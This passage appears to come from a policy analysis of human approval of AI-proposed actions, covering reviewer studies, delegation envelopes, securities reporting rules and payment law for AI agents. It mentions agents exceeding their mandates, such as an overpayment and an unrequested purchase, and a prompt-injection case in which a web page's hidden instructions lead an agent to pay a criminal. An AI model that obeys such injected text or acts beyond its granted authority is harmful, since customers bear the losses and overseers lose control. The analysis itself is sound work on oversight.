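| The same facts, with their combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The best screen more than halved the unsafe approvals. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step only rearranged the facts, and its benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Reviewers with the best screen still approved about one unsafe request in four. They also took twice as long as those with the simplest screen and turned down more legitimate requests. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers who worked on invented cases and could check each request against a user's explicit restriction. An officer deciding whether closure is the right response to twelve transfers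 has no such restriction to check.

Policy advice has also moved towards better approval. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society agreed on ten principles for managing agents, the last of which is human oversight. Because people cannot approve every action in a long chain, the contributors recommend structured human decisions at defined points, with closer scrutiny of actions that are riskier, more sensitive or harder to reverse. People can approve actions beforehand, monitor them live, review them in batches or oversee them with the help of other AI systems. As an agent proves reliable, an organisation may relax its approval requirements.

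The Singapore principle places no limit on what an agent may propose. Some tools that agent developers already use also weaken the steering argument. LangChain's software, for example, lets a person edit a proposed action as well as approve or reject it, and in Romer and Rosenthal's model the proposer gets its way only when the approver cannot amend the proposal. The plan to relax approval as reliability grows is more contentious. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, very accurate systems most erode the knowledge people would need to take over again.

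### The same checks for everyone

The model enforces Schulman's leash on itself, so the leash works only if the model behaves as intended. The identity and payments company ChainIT puts the checks outside the model. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's protocol, in which people, organisations and AI agents can all propose a payment and every proposal passes through the same controls.

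The protocol first turns the proposal into a defined transaction, with fields such as the payer, payee, destination account, amount and currency. Software computes a digest of these fields, a short code that changes if any field changes. It checks who is acting, whether the organisation has given them authority for this payment, whether the evidence is fresh and what the organisation's policy requires. It also sets aside part of the relevant spending limit, so that two simultaneous requests cannot use the same money. If a person must approve the payment, they approve that exact digest. The software then issues a credential that works once, for that payment only, and the payment system recomputes the digest before accepting it. If someone changes the beneficiary's account number after the approval, the digests no longer match and the process starts again. This would help the practitioner whose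 agent did something other than what they had approved.

In the worked example, a finance director called Jane may approve payments up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000. She has authorised a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice without asking anyone. When it proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor, Jane and the second approver must both authorise the payment, as they must for a $60,000 transfer that Jane initiates herself. Two people are therefore accountable for the agent's proposal, as they are for Jane's, and their approval does not raise the agent's own limits.

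This is close to ideal for opponents of a bar. Once a proposal has become a defined transaction, it must pass the same checks whether a person or a machine proposed it, so a ban on machine proposals would seem to add nothing.

But the protocol starts with a proposal, so it cannot evaluate options the system never proposed. A digest can prove that the officer approved closing this account on this date, but it does not record the payment cap that the system left out. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol cannot protect an authorised person from deception about a payment's purpose or an invoice's legitimacy. They also concede that when an agent rather than a person initiates a payment, no human is present to notice an unfamiliar payee or a changed account. *Provable Authority* describes a design that its authors' company sells, and reports no results from the design's use.

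### What silence costs

So far, opponents of a bar have argued that machine proposals are tolerable. They also argue that these proposals are valuable, because much can be lost when nobody proposes an action.

An AI system's proposals can provide most of the value even when the reviewer approves all of them. Suppose a bank's system raises 1,000 fraud alerts and proposes blocking a payment with each one. One alert in five is correct. A correct block saves 4,000, a wrong one loses 50, and each review costs 10. A reviewer who approves every block saves 800,000 on the 200 correct ones, loses 40,000 on the 800 wrong ones and costs 10,000, for a net gain of 750,000. A perfect reviewer would refuse the 800 wrong blocks and gain 790,000, so the reviewer who approves everything still achieves about 95% of the possible gain.

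A formal bar could keep that value, since the system could send the officer the same facts without recommending a block. But an officer who missed just ten of the 200 frauds would do no better than the lazy approver, even without blocking any legitimate payments, because ten misses cost 40,000. A strict bar would do far worse if it left the bank's staff to find the frauds by themselves.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a wrong action costs 50. Blocking one payment by mistake may require little more than a telephone call and an apology, but wrongly closing an account could leave a small business unable to pay its staff. The table therefore compares a cost of 50 with a cost of 4,000, which is as much as a correct action saves, for four kinds of reviewer. Two of them approve correct and incorrect proposals at the rates Hossain and colleagues measured for legitimate and unsafe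 requests. Those rates come from a different task and serve here only as plausible examples of imperfect review.

| Reviewer | Gain if a wrong action costs 50 | Gain if it costs 4,000 | Gain disappears when a wrong action costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 750,000 | −2,410,000 | about 990 |
| Performs as with the simplest screen | about 701,000 | about −1,037,000 | about 1,640 |
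| Performs as with the best screen | 667,000 | about −97,000 | 3,500 |
| Makes no mistakes | 790,000 | 790,000 | never |

When mistakes cost little, careful but imperfect review does worse than no review. The reviewer with the best screen refuses about 14% of the correct blocks, and each of those refusals gives up 4,000 to avoid losses of 50. With these figures, unless the reviewer were perfect, the bank would do best to let the system block payments alone, for a gain of 760,000.

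The conclusion reverses as mistakes become more expensive. Once a wrong action costs more than about 494, a perfect reviewer's refusals are worth more than everything the bank would gain by approving all the proposals. Above about 990, a bank whose staff approve everything would be better off without the system. At 4,000, even a reviewer who accepts every correct proposal must refuse about three-quarters of the wrong ones for the bank to break even, and the bank would not break even with either screen in the table.

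An initiation bar helps prevent expensive mistakes only if officers make fewer of them when they start from the facts than when they start from a recommendation. The bank could also have the system propose less often. When a wrong action costs 4,000, approving every proposal pays once slightly more than half of them are correct, so a system that held back its weaker cases could be worth having even if officers approved its proposals without checking them.

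The result of the calculation depends on whose money it counts. The savings from stopping fraud go largely to the bank and to fraud victims, while most of the cost of a wrongful closure falls on the customer. A bank that counted only its own losses might put that cost at 50 where the customer would put it at 4,000, and would conclude in good faith that its approvers hardly matter.

The value of an AI system's prompts can be hard to measure. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* describes a program in electronic health records that identifies inpatients at risk of opioid use disorder. After its introduction, 1.51% of hospitalised adults had a consultation with addiction specialists, compared with 1.35% before, and the odds were similar after adjustment. Among patients who had a consultation, the odds of readmission within 30 days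 were about half as high as before (adjusted odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.30 to 0.91), but the readmission rate for all adult patients did not change. The screener may have directed the specialists to patients they could help more, or the patients who saw a specialist may simply have differed between the two periods.

### Deciding in advance

The bank that gains most by removing its reviewer has ended up with a standing mandate, and some writers think most organisations that use agents will need one too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that people cannot approve every action, because one user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. People who face that many prompts start approving by reflex, which makes them less safe. The paper suggests that a user or administrator instead set a policy in advance, enforced by software, that limits things like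 spending and access to data. Only unusual requests would go to a person.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the permitted region a delegation envelope. They observe that institutions already delegate by ratifying rules and don't approve every action taken under them. An action lies inside the envelope if it meets four conditions: it fits the meaning of the task, it relies on admissible evidence, it follows a permitted method, and the agent has the institution's authority for it. In symbols, if A is the set of available actions, the envelope is

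D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)},

where the four Greek letters stand for the four conditions and ∧ means "and". Inside the envelope the agent acts alone. At the edge it must ask, and outside it must refer the matter to someone or do nothing.

One example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must use the current travel policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old. Within those limits, it can place a hold on a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It asks for approval if the new fare is close to the cap, and it cannot change an international itinerary without approval.

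Often an agent can't be sure that a condition is met, so Armesto and Kolb also define a version in which the required confidence rises with the severity of the action. If the four conditions are independent and an agent is 97% sure of each, it is only about 89% sure that all four are met. That might be enough to hold a fare, but a bank might require 99% for closing an account, which means nearly 99.8% confidence in each condition.

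Permitted steps can also add up to something the rules forbid. For example, an institution may let someone draft payments and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted. The envelope of permitted actions therefore needs rules for sequences as well as single actions. Without them, a bank's agent that is allowed to lower a customer's payment cap a little each day could keep doing so until the account was effectively closed.

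The most serious objection to a standing mandate is that someone has to write its limits before the situation exists. Twelve transfers from strangers, each going abroad within the hour, could be the work of a money mule or a collection for relatives after an earthquake. An officer who reads the file might remember the news, but limits written in January do not mention an earthquake in June. The bank can add a condition that sends unusual cases to a person, as ChainIT's protocol does when the evidence has materially changed. But something must then recognise which cases are unusual in a way that matters, and that takes much of the judgement the mandate was meant to make unnecessary.

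People seem to sense the problem when they write such rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second decided only those that an AI reviewer passed on to them. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

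The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left most decisions for the user to make when the agent was about to act. The categories help explain this choice, since a "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy a $25 lounge pass the user had not asked for.

Writing rules did not make people safer. After adjustment, the third group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group asked to approve each action. People in the third group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The study is therefore evidence against approval at least as much as against standing rules. However, Yan assigned some of the third group later and not at random, and no participant risked losing real money or files.

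Armesto and Kolb report no experiments of their own, and they accept that some norms are tacit, disputed or quick to change. In those cases they want the system to show that nobody has authorized it to act, rather than have someone write a better limit. This returns the case to a person.

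## Securities trading: records of who decided and who suggested the trade

Securities law allows software to initiate trades, which an initiation bar would forbid. Software buys and sells shares without human approval, and MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading partly by whether a computer determines matters such as "whether to initiate the order". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which governs firms that trade this way, covers algorithms that determine which instrument to buy or sell. Its testing requirements exempt these algorithms if people execute the resulting orders manually.

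Firms still have to account for where a trade came from. One set of rules requires them to tell the regulator which person or algorithm was responsible for certain decisions. Another gives them extra duties when the firm, rather than the client, suggested the trade. The rules can therefore treat a trade as decided by the client but suggested by the firm.

### Who made the decision

Investment firms in the EU must report each trade to their national regulator by the end of the next working day. Delegated Regulation 2017/590 lists 65 fields for the report, and the UK kept a nearly identical list when it left the EU. Most fields describe the trade and its parties, but fields 57 and 59 identify who inside the firm was responsible for the trade.

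Article 8 of the regulation governs field 57. The UK version, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes as *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, applies when a person or algorithm within a firm decides to buy or sell a specific instrument. The firm must enter the person's national identifier or the algorithm's code, but only if it is trading for itself or under a discretionary mandate, which is a client's standing mandate for the firm to choose their investments.

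An algorithm's code must meet three conditions:

- it is unique to each set of code or trading strategy that makes up the algorithm, whatever the algorithm trades;
- the firm uses it consistently for that algorithm or version;
- it is unique over time, so a new algorithm cannot take over an old one's code.

These conditions suit a strategy the firm wrote itself. They are harder to apply to an assistant built on another company's language model, because a vendor update can change which shares the assistant picks even when the firm's code and stated strategy stay the same.

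Article 9 governs field 59, which covers execution. Under the FCA's version, *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*, the firm must identify the person or algorithm that determined the trading venue, the firm to receive the order or any other condition of execution. The same report can therefore name a portfolio manager in field 57 and a routing algorithm in field 59. Firms must always complete field 59. If the client dictated the details of the trade, they enter the code "NORE", according to *Guidelines MiFID II transaction reporting* from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

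The regulation's recitals give market surveillance as the reason for both fields. Whoever chooses trades or decides how to execute them may be manipulating the market, and investigators need a stable identifier to connect suspicious trades across instruments and dates. They would need it just as much if a person had carefully reviewed every trade, since the purpose has little to do with protecting anyone from a poor proposal.

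ESMA also had to settle when a trade under a standing instruction involves no further decision and so need not be reported. If an investor chooses in advance to reinvest dividends in more shares, the firm need not report the later purchases. A firm that bundles clients' regular savings into a block order must report the order, because someone still makes some decision at the time.

### One entry for a shared decision

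Suppose an AI system proposes 200 trades to a portfolio manager who invests clients' money under discretionary mandates, and the manager approves 190. The system initiated each of those trades and the manager approved it, but field 57 holds only one identifier per trade.

When several people take a decision, Article 8 requires the firm to pick the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it has set in advance. The article does not mention decisions made jointly by a person and an algorithm, although Article 9 does for execution. ESMA's guidelines partly fill this gap by instructing firms to enter the algorithm's code when the algorithm is "primarily responsible" for the investment decision.

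A 2025 EU regulation on crypto-asset firms' records is more explicit about decisions that involve both a person and an algorithm. Its Article 8, as reproduced in Springlex's *Identification of person or computer algorithm within the crypto-asset service provider* (2025), requires the firm to record whichever has primary responsibility. The recitals again cite market abuse, including manipulation through algorithmic trading.

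Under either regulation, the firm might name the manager for all 190 trades. The entries would then look the same as those of a manager who had thought of every trade alone. If the firm named the algorithm, field 57 would not show that a person had approved the trades. The field records responsibility for a decision, which is related to initiation but different from it.

The UK will keep both fields in its new regime, renumbered 51 and 52. The FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments Instrument 2026* (2026), which takes effect on 3 April 2028, also covers investment decisions made by "more than one person or algorithm". It requires the firm to determine "the person" with primary responsibility. Read literally, this would make the firm name a human whenever one took part. The FCA may not have intended this, since its rule on shared execution decisions refers to "the person" in one paragraph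 and "the person or algorithm" in the next.

The accompanying guidance is more useful against nominal approvers. The FCA expects the person named to have some practical involvement in the decisions, and warns that it may be inappropriate to name senior managers who have little to do with individual trades. A firm could not easily list its head of investments as the decision-maker for everything an AI system picks, but it could still name the portfolio manager who approved 190 trades, even if the approvals were very quick.

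The same instrument requires UK trading venues to keep records of orders for at least five years, including who or what was responsible for the investment decision. If the venue's member is itself subject to transaction reporting, the venue records the person or algorithm responsible. For other members, it records an algorithm if one made the decision and leaves the field blank if a person did.

The FCA kept these fields when it shortened the list. It cut the total from 65 fields to 52 and expects all its reforms to save firms more than £100 million a year, according to its *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026). It dropped the short-selling indicator and four others because they offered limited supervisory value, as its *PS26/15* (2026) explains.

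The existing regulation still applies in the EU. ESMA consulted on amending it, but its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025) proposed no changes, so that ESMA could first review financial reporting as a whole. That review led to ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026), which recommends that firms report each transaction once instead of under several overlapping laws, and leaves the choice of data fields for later. The new system would start in the second half of 2031 at the earliest, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* (2026).

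### Who had the idea

A client can approve a trade without having initiated it, and the difference matters legally under MiFID II. A firm that carries out a client's order must normally check that the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the product. Article 25(4) lets the firm skip this check, in what is called an "execution-only" service, if it meets four conditions. The product must be non-complex, such as ordinary listed shares. The firm must warn the client that it is not making the check, comply with the rules on conflicts of interest, and provide the service at the client's initiative.

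Under Recital 85 of the directive, a service is not at the client's initiative if the client requests it in response to a personalised communication, from the firm or on its behalf, that contains an invitation or is intended to influence the client about a specific instrument or transaction. A message telling a client that an energy fund would fill a gap in their savings is one example, and AI assistants are good at writing such messages. If the client buys the fund in response, the purchase is not at their initiative. Advertising to the general public does not have this effect, so a client who buys the fund after seeing a poster has taken the initiative.

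The test covers attempts to influence as well as invitations, so a firm cannot escape it just by leaving out the word "buy". A strict bar would have to draw a similar line between a risk score that informs an officer and one that amounts to a hint. In securities law, however, a firm that crosses the line may still make the suggestion, but it has to do more checking.

The consequences are heavier for firms from outside the EU. A member state can require such a firm to open an authorised branch before it serves retail clients. Article 42 lifts this requirement if the client approaches the firm at their "own exclusive initiative", which lawyers call reverse solicitation. The exemption does not apply if the firm or someone acting for it solicits the client, even if the client is willing. A genuine approach from a client also does not allow the firm to market new categories of product to that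 client.

Reverse solicitation is the closest parallel in these rules to a bar on initiation. The same trade, with the same consenting client, can be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the client or the firm approached the other first. But the restriction applies to unauthorised firms, whether they use people or machines, and a firm can escape it by becoming authorised.

Firms have also tried to make trades look like the client's idea. In January 2021, ESMA warned that some were using general contract terms or online "I agree" boxes in which clients declared that every transaction was their own idea. Such a declaration does not change who solicited whom. A bank under an initiation bar would be similarly tempted to have its compliance officers sign a statement that each closure was their own idea.

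### Recommendations and discretion in the United States

American rules attach most of their duties to recommendations rather than to trades the client initiates. The order record contains less about who suggested a trade than many brokers' forms would lead a reader to expect. Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to record every customer order in a memorandum. It must show the terms, the account, the relevant times, the employee responsible for the account and anyone else who entered or accepted the order. If the customer entered the order electronically, the memorandum notes that instead. The firm must mark any order placed under discretionary authority.

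The rule does not require the firm to record whether it solicited the order, but firms commonly label each trade "solicited" or "unsolicited" on the order ticket anyway. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees broker-dealers, has disciplined brokers for marking solicited trades as unsolicited, because this makes the firm's records inaccurate. Section 4(a)(4) of the Securities Act also exempts brokers' transactions on customers' orders from registration, but does not exempt the solicitation of those orders.

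FINRA's Rule 3260 governs discretionary accounts. The customer must first give written authority to a "stated individual or individuals", and the firm must accept the account in writing. A person the firm has designated must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the accounts frequently for excessive trading. The rule combines a standing mandate with a second person's check, which can come after the order has been placed.

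A broker does not need this written authority to choose only the price or time of a customer's order if the customer has specified the security, the amount and whether to buy or sell. This exception generally lasts until the end of the business day. The rule therefore separates deciding what to trade from deciding when to carry out the trade, much as fields 57 and 59 do. Its reference to stated individuals implies that a human will exercise the discretion, and it is unclear how a customer could give the same authority to an AI agent.

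When a broker-dealer recommends a securities transaction or investment strategy to a retail customer, Regulation Best Interest requires the firm to act in the customer's best interest and not put its own interests first. The firm must disclose material facts about the recommendation, exercise reasonable care in making it and maintain policies for handling conflicts of interest. The regulation does not define "recommendation". The SEC considers whether a communication could reasonably be seen as a "call to action" and whether it would influence an investor to trade a particular security. A message tailored to one customer is more likely to count as a recommendation. The firm has all of these duties even when the customer agrees to the trade.

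Neither American nor European regulators have written a separate rule for AI agents' suggestions. In December 2025, FINRA warned that agents might act without human validation and approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or take steps that are hard to trace. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's January 2026 post for FINRA, described trade execution agents that analyse markets, generate strategies and carry out transactions with varying levels of human oversight. The post created no new requirements and reminded firms that FINRA's existing rules are meant to be technology-neutral. ESMA's 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services similarly held a firm's management responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

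### One purchase, with and without a suggestion

Suppose a client with an ordinary account at an EU broker buys 100 shares in a listed energy company. In one version, the client has read about the company and orders the shares through the broker's app. In the other, the broker's AI assistant messages the client that their savings include no energy shares and recommends buying 100 of the company's shares. The client thinks it over and presses "approve". In both versions, the broker executes the order on the client's behalf rather than selling the client its own shares.

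Under ESMA's guidelines, recommendations and advice are not investment decisions, and the client has made the decision even if the firm recommended the instrument. Field 57 is therefore blank in both versions, as is field 12, which identifies anyone who decides on the buyer's behalf under a power of representation. Field 59 depends on who arranged the execution, not on who suggested the shares. A regulator with only the two transaction reports could not tell which purchase the machine had proposed.

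The broker's duties to the client do change when the assistant suggests the purchase, because its message is a personal recommendation and therefore counts as investment advice from the broker. The broker must assess whether the purchase suits the client's knowledge, finances, goals and tolerance for loss, and must normally give a retail client a written explanation before the trade. None of this is required if the purchase was the client's own idea. ESMA has also issued answers on how firms should record when they gave advice, and on advice that leads to no transaction.

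The table adds a third version, in which the assistant decides alone and buys the shares under a discretionary mandate. The last two rows show how the US rules would apply to the same purchases at a broker-dealer.

| | Client's own idea | Assistant suggests, client approves | Assistant buys under a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field 12 | Blank | Blank | The broker's code |
| Field 57 | Blank | Blank | The algorithm's code |
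| EU duties to the client | Execution-only service possible | Suitability assessment and written explanation | Suitability assessment |
| US order memorandum | No discretionary mark | No discretionary mark | Marked discretionary |
| US duties to the customer | No recommendation, so Regulation Best Interest does not apply | Regulation Best Interest applies | Rule 3260 requires written authority and the firm's approval of the order |

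If the broker sold the client shares from its own holdings, it would be dealing on its own account and would have to complete Field 57 in its report, even if the client had initiated the trade. ESMA reasons that a firm that puts its own books at risk has made an investment decision.

The records are weakest when the AI agent belongs to the client. Suppose a client authorizes a software company's agent to buy shares through the broker's app. Fields 57 and 59 don't apply to the agent because they cover algorithms within the investment firm. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 Annex I* (2017) allows only a legal entity's code or a natural person's identifier in Field 12, so software can't be entered there either. Unless the software company holds the authority to decide, the purchase will probably look like the client's own decision.

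The broker's duties would probably also be light, because the suggestion did not come from the broker or anyone acting for it. The software company might need authorisation as an investment adviser, but that is separate from what the broker must record. The UK's new regime will add the code "DEAU" to the execution field for trades where a firm gives its client direct electronic access to a market. The code will not show whether a person or a program thought of the trade.

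### Why the source of the idea matters

Securities law imposes extra duties on a firm that suggests a trade, largely because the firm may gain from it. The firm may earn a commission when the client buys, or may want to sell shares it holds. Clients get this protection even though they are free to refuse, which supports the argument that a proposer's interests still matter when the other person can refuse. But the law only regulates the suggestions, and an authorised firm can make as many as it likes.

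The same reasoning applies to an AI assistant that a broker has adjusted to favour the broker's own funds, because the broker earns a commission even though the assistant doesn't. This reasoning doesn't make the assistant's proposal worse than the same proposal from a human salesperson, and the law imposes the same duties on both. Supporters of an initiation bar would need another reason to single out machines, such as the scale at which they can search for persuasive options or their effect on people's skills.

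The securities rules also protect the person who approves the action, whereas closing a bank account puts the customer, not the approver, at risk. A client who approves a bad trade bears the loss, so it makes sense to require whoever suggested the trade to serve the client's interests. A compliance officer who approves a mistaken closure loses nothing directly, and the officer and the AI system both serve the bank. A duty to give the officer suitable advice could therefore leave the customer unprotected. A closer equivalent would require the bank to show that the facts of the customer's case justified any closure its staff or software had proposed.

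## Payments and bank accounts: who counts as initiating a transfer

Securities law puts duties on a firm that suggests a trade, but under payments law the main question is who gave the order to pay. The answer can determine whether the bank must check the customer's identity and who bears the loss if the payment goes wrong.

This sense of "initiate" is narrower than the one used in an initiation bar. Suppose an AI agent notices that a customer's electricity bill is due and messages the customer, who opens the bank's app and pays. The agent initiated the action in the bar's sense, because it proposed a specific payment for the customer to decide on, but under payments law the customer initiated the transfer. Payments law covers what Wu and colleagues call command authority, while an initiation bar restricts proposal authority. A rule that stops software from "initiating payments" may therefore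 still let it propose any number of them.

### Consent and authentication in the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, the payer, someone acting on the payer's behalf, or the payee can initiate a payment. In each case, the payment counts as authorised only if the payer consents. Consent can cover a series of payments, and the payer can give it after the money has moved if the bank and the payer have agreed to this. PSD2 therefore allows later approval in principle, but how that approval affects responsibility is a separate question, which agency law covers under ratification.

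When the payer initiates an electronic payment, the bank must apply strong customer authentication in addition to having the payer's consent. This means checking at least two of something the customer knows (such as a password), something the customer has (such as a phone) and something the customer is (such as a fingerprint). For a remote payment, the check must also produce a code tied to a specific amount and payee, which stops working if either changes.

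This check is a problem for an agent that finds a cheap flight while the customer is asleep, because the agent can't provide the customer's fingerprint. A bank may skip the check for remote payments of up to €30, within a cumulative limit, or for payees the customer has listed as trusted beneficiaries. An agent could therefore pay a landlord on that list, but probably not an airline the customer has never used.

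Payments that the payee initiates work differently. When a customer subscribes to a streaming service, they authenticate once, when they agree to the mandate. The service then charges their card each month without another check, because the customer takes no part in those charges. Payment companies call these merchant-initiated transactions. If an agent's purchases belonged in this category, the customer could authenticate once and leave the agent to shop.

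Grabowski and Costea (2026), in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence*, conclude that payments made by a customer's AI agent are not merchant-initiated transactions. In those transactions, the payee starts the payment within the card scheme's own processing. An agent that chooses and pays for a flight is working for the payer, and the airline has no standing permission to collect anything. The classification also affects refunds. PSD2 lets a payer reclaim a payment that the payee initiated if the authorisation didn't state an exact amount and the charge was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. A customer whose own agent overspends has no such right, although the customer gets a stronger check before the payment than in a merchant-initiated transaction.

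Grabowski and Costea compare three ways to set up agent payments. In the first, the agent starts payments from a bank account using only a technical protocol. Its provider may then be offering a "payment initiation service", which requires a licence and strong authentication. They liken this to screen scraping, in which software logs in to a bank's website as though it were the customer. In the second, a licensed payment company takes part. In the third, contracts separate the company that provides the agent from a company that holds the card or account details, an arrangement that can often operate much like a digital wallet. They find that existing law only partly addresses the risks, and would prefer the EU's AI Act to list agent payments expressly as a high-risk use. That would impose duties such as human oversight, but it would not stop agents from starting payments.

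The EU is replacing PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state, and a third directive, which each state must write into its own law. In 2023, the European Commission proposed giving payers the same unconditional refund right for merchant-initiated transactions as for direct debits, which would make it matter more whether an agent's purchase counts as merchant-initiated. A lawyer's blog post of 30 April 2026, *It's... PSD3 Time! Well, Almost*, reported that the two laws had not yet been published and would apply 18 months after publication. They therefore cannot apply before late 2027, and PSD2 governs agent payments until at least then.

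The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects AI to "initiate transactions" and carry out decisions within agreed limits, and has commissioned a review of how this would affect retail finance. It is also working with the Treasury to consider whether payment rules need to change to support payments by AI agents, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*.

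### Handing over a password in the United States

Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, who bears the loss from a transfer depends partly on who initiated it. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The law usually caps the consumer's loss on such a transfer at $50 or $500, depending on how quickly they report the problem, and the bank bears the rest.

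A transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who initiated it the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary on the regulation uses the example of a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker, who then takes more than the consumer allowed. The consumer is fully liable until they notify the bank.

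Suppose a customer gives an AI agent their banking password and tells it to pay bills of up to $500, and it pays a contractor $2,000 for a $200 job. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the agent cannot count as having initiated the transfer. Either the customer initiated it, using the agent as a tool, or the company that runs the agent did, using a password the customer had supplied. Either way, the transfer does not count as unauthorised, and the customer has to recover the money from the contractor or the agent's provider.

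Other cases come out differently, and at least one is unsettled:

| What happened | Unauthorised under the Act? |
|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its instructions, using a password the customer gave it | Probably not |
| The agent's provider does the same after the customer has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | Yes |
| A criminal poses as an AI agent and tricks the customer into supplying the password | Yes, because the criminal obtained access by fraud |
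| A genuine agent reads a web page with hidden instructions from a criminal, and pays the criminal | Unclear |

In the last case, the bank could argue that the customer supplied the password and must bear the loss. The customer could answer that the criminal initiated the transfer and never received the password. The statute was written with cards and cash machines in mind, and its wording does not settle which argument is right. According to Hunton, a law firm that advises banks, regulators have indicated that the law on customer authorisation and liability may need clarifying for transfers that autonomous software carries out.

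Under the EU's PSD2, whether the $2,000 payment was authorised would depend instead on whether the payer consented to it. If the payer denies consenting, a record that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove consent. But the payer must also keep those credentials safe, and one who fails to do so through gross negligence can be liable for the full loss. A customer who gave a password to an unlicensed agent might therefore have to bear the loss even after showing that they never agreed to pay $2,000.

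Both systems depend on facts that the bank cannot see when a customer shares a password with an agent. Hunton points out that the bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent that logs in with the customer's password from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which the company announced in September 2025, is an attempt to create that trail. It replaces the shared password with mandates, digital documents that carry a cryptographic signature and show what the customer agreed to. Suppose a customer wants a waterproof jacket for less than $150. If the customer stays to approve the purchase, it goes like this:

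1. The customer describes the jacket, and the agent records the request in an Intent Mandate.
2. The agent finds a jacket. The shop draws up a cart with the item, price and delivery terms, and signs it as a commitment to sell on those terms.
3. The customer looks at the cart on a trusted screen and signs it. The result is a Cart Mandate, which fixes the exact jacket and the exact price.
4. A Payment Mandate goes to the card network and the bank that issued the card. It tells them that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

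The customer asked for a jacket, but the agent proposed the specific one, so the arrangement is an approval rule. The customer's signature in step 3 serves much the same purpose as the approval in ChainIT's protocol, because changing the price or the item afterwards would invalidate the signature.

When the customer will be absent at the time of purchase, the important signature comes beforehand, on an Intent Mandate. This sets the price limit, the timing and any other conditions, such as a requirement that the shop accept returns. It also has an expiry date and restates the request in the agent's words, so the customer can see how the agent understood it. If a suitable jacket drops to $140 three weeks later, the agent generates the Cart Mandate and buys it without asking again. A shop that doubts whether its jacket matches the request can require the customer to come back and confirm. The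 Payment Mandate records that the customer was absent, which the bank can consider when deciding whether to allow the payment.

The customer's signature on this standing mandate is good evidence in only some disputes. If the agent buys a jacket for $190, the signed limit shows that it exceeded its authority. If it buys one within the limit, for $140, that the customer finds ugly, the customer probably has to accept the purchase. And if the agent suggested that the customer needed a jacket and then drafted the Intent Mandate, the signature doesn't show whose idea the purchase was.

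Signing in advance is also hard to reconcile with PSD2, which ties an authentication code to one amount and one payee, while an Intent Mandate may set a maximum price and name no shop. A signature on the mandate would therefore not meet the requirement on its own. The customer's bank might have to bring the customer back to authenticate, even though signing in advance is meant to let the customer be absent.

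### Whether an AI system can be the maker

Firms usually safeguard payments with dual control. An employee called the maker enters the payee, account number and amount, and the system holds the payment. A second employee, the checker, logs in separately, compares the entry with the invoice or other source, and releases or rejects the payment. Neither employee can do both jobs for the same payment.

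In March 2010, criminals used an employee's stolen login to send $440,000 from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri land title company, to a bank account in Cyprus. The company had declined its bank's offer of dual control. US consumer rules on unauthorised transfers do not cover business accounts, and under the commercial code a customer that refuses a reasonable security procedure can be liable for the loss. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Choice Escrow had to bear the loss.

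An AI system could do a maker's work by reading an invoice, filling in the fields and submitting the payment for release. If a person then checks the payment, the firm has followed an approval rule. Whether this still counts as dual control depends on why the firm requires a second person. If the aim is to catch typing errors, an accurate AI system and a careful checker may do better than two tired clerks. But if the second person is there so that fraud would take two dishonest people, an AI maker reduces that number to one. To keep both protections, a firm would need a second human checker for payments that the AI system enters.

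Shared logins are a more immediate danger. If the maker and the checker both let the same agent work in their browsers, the agent holds both sets of credentials and could enter a payment and release it. The bank's records would show that two employees had handled the payment. The problem is milder when the agent drafts the payment and an employee copies it into the system. The checker may still assume that the employee has seen the invoice, when the employee is trusting the agent to have read it properly.

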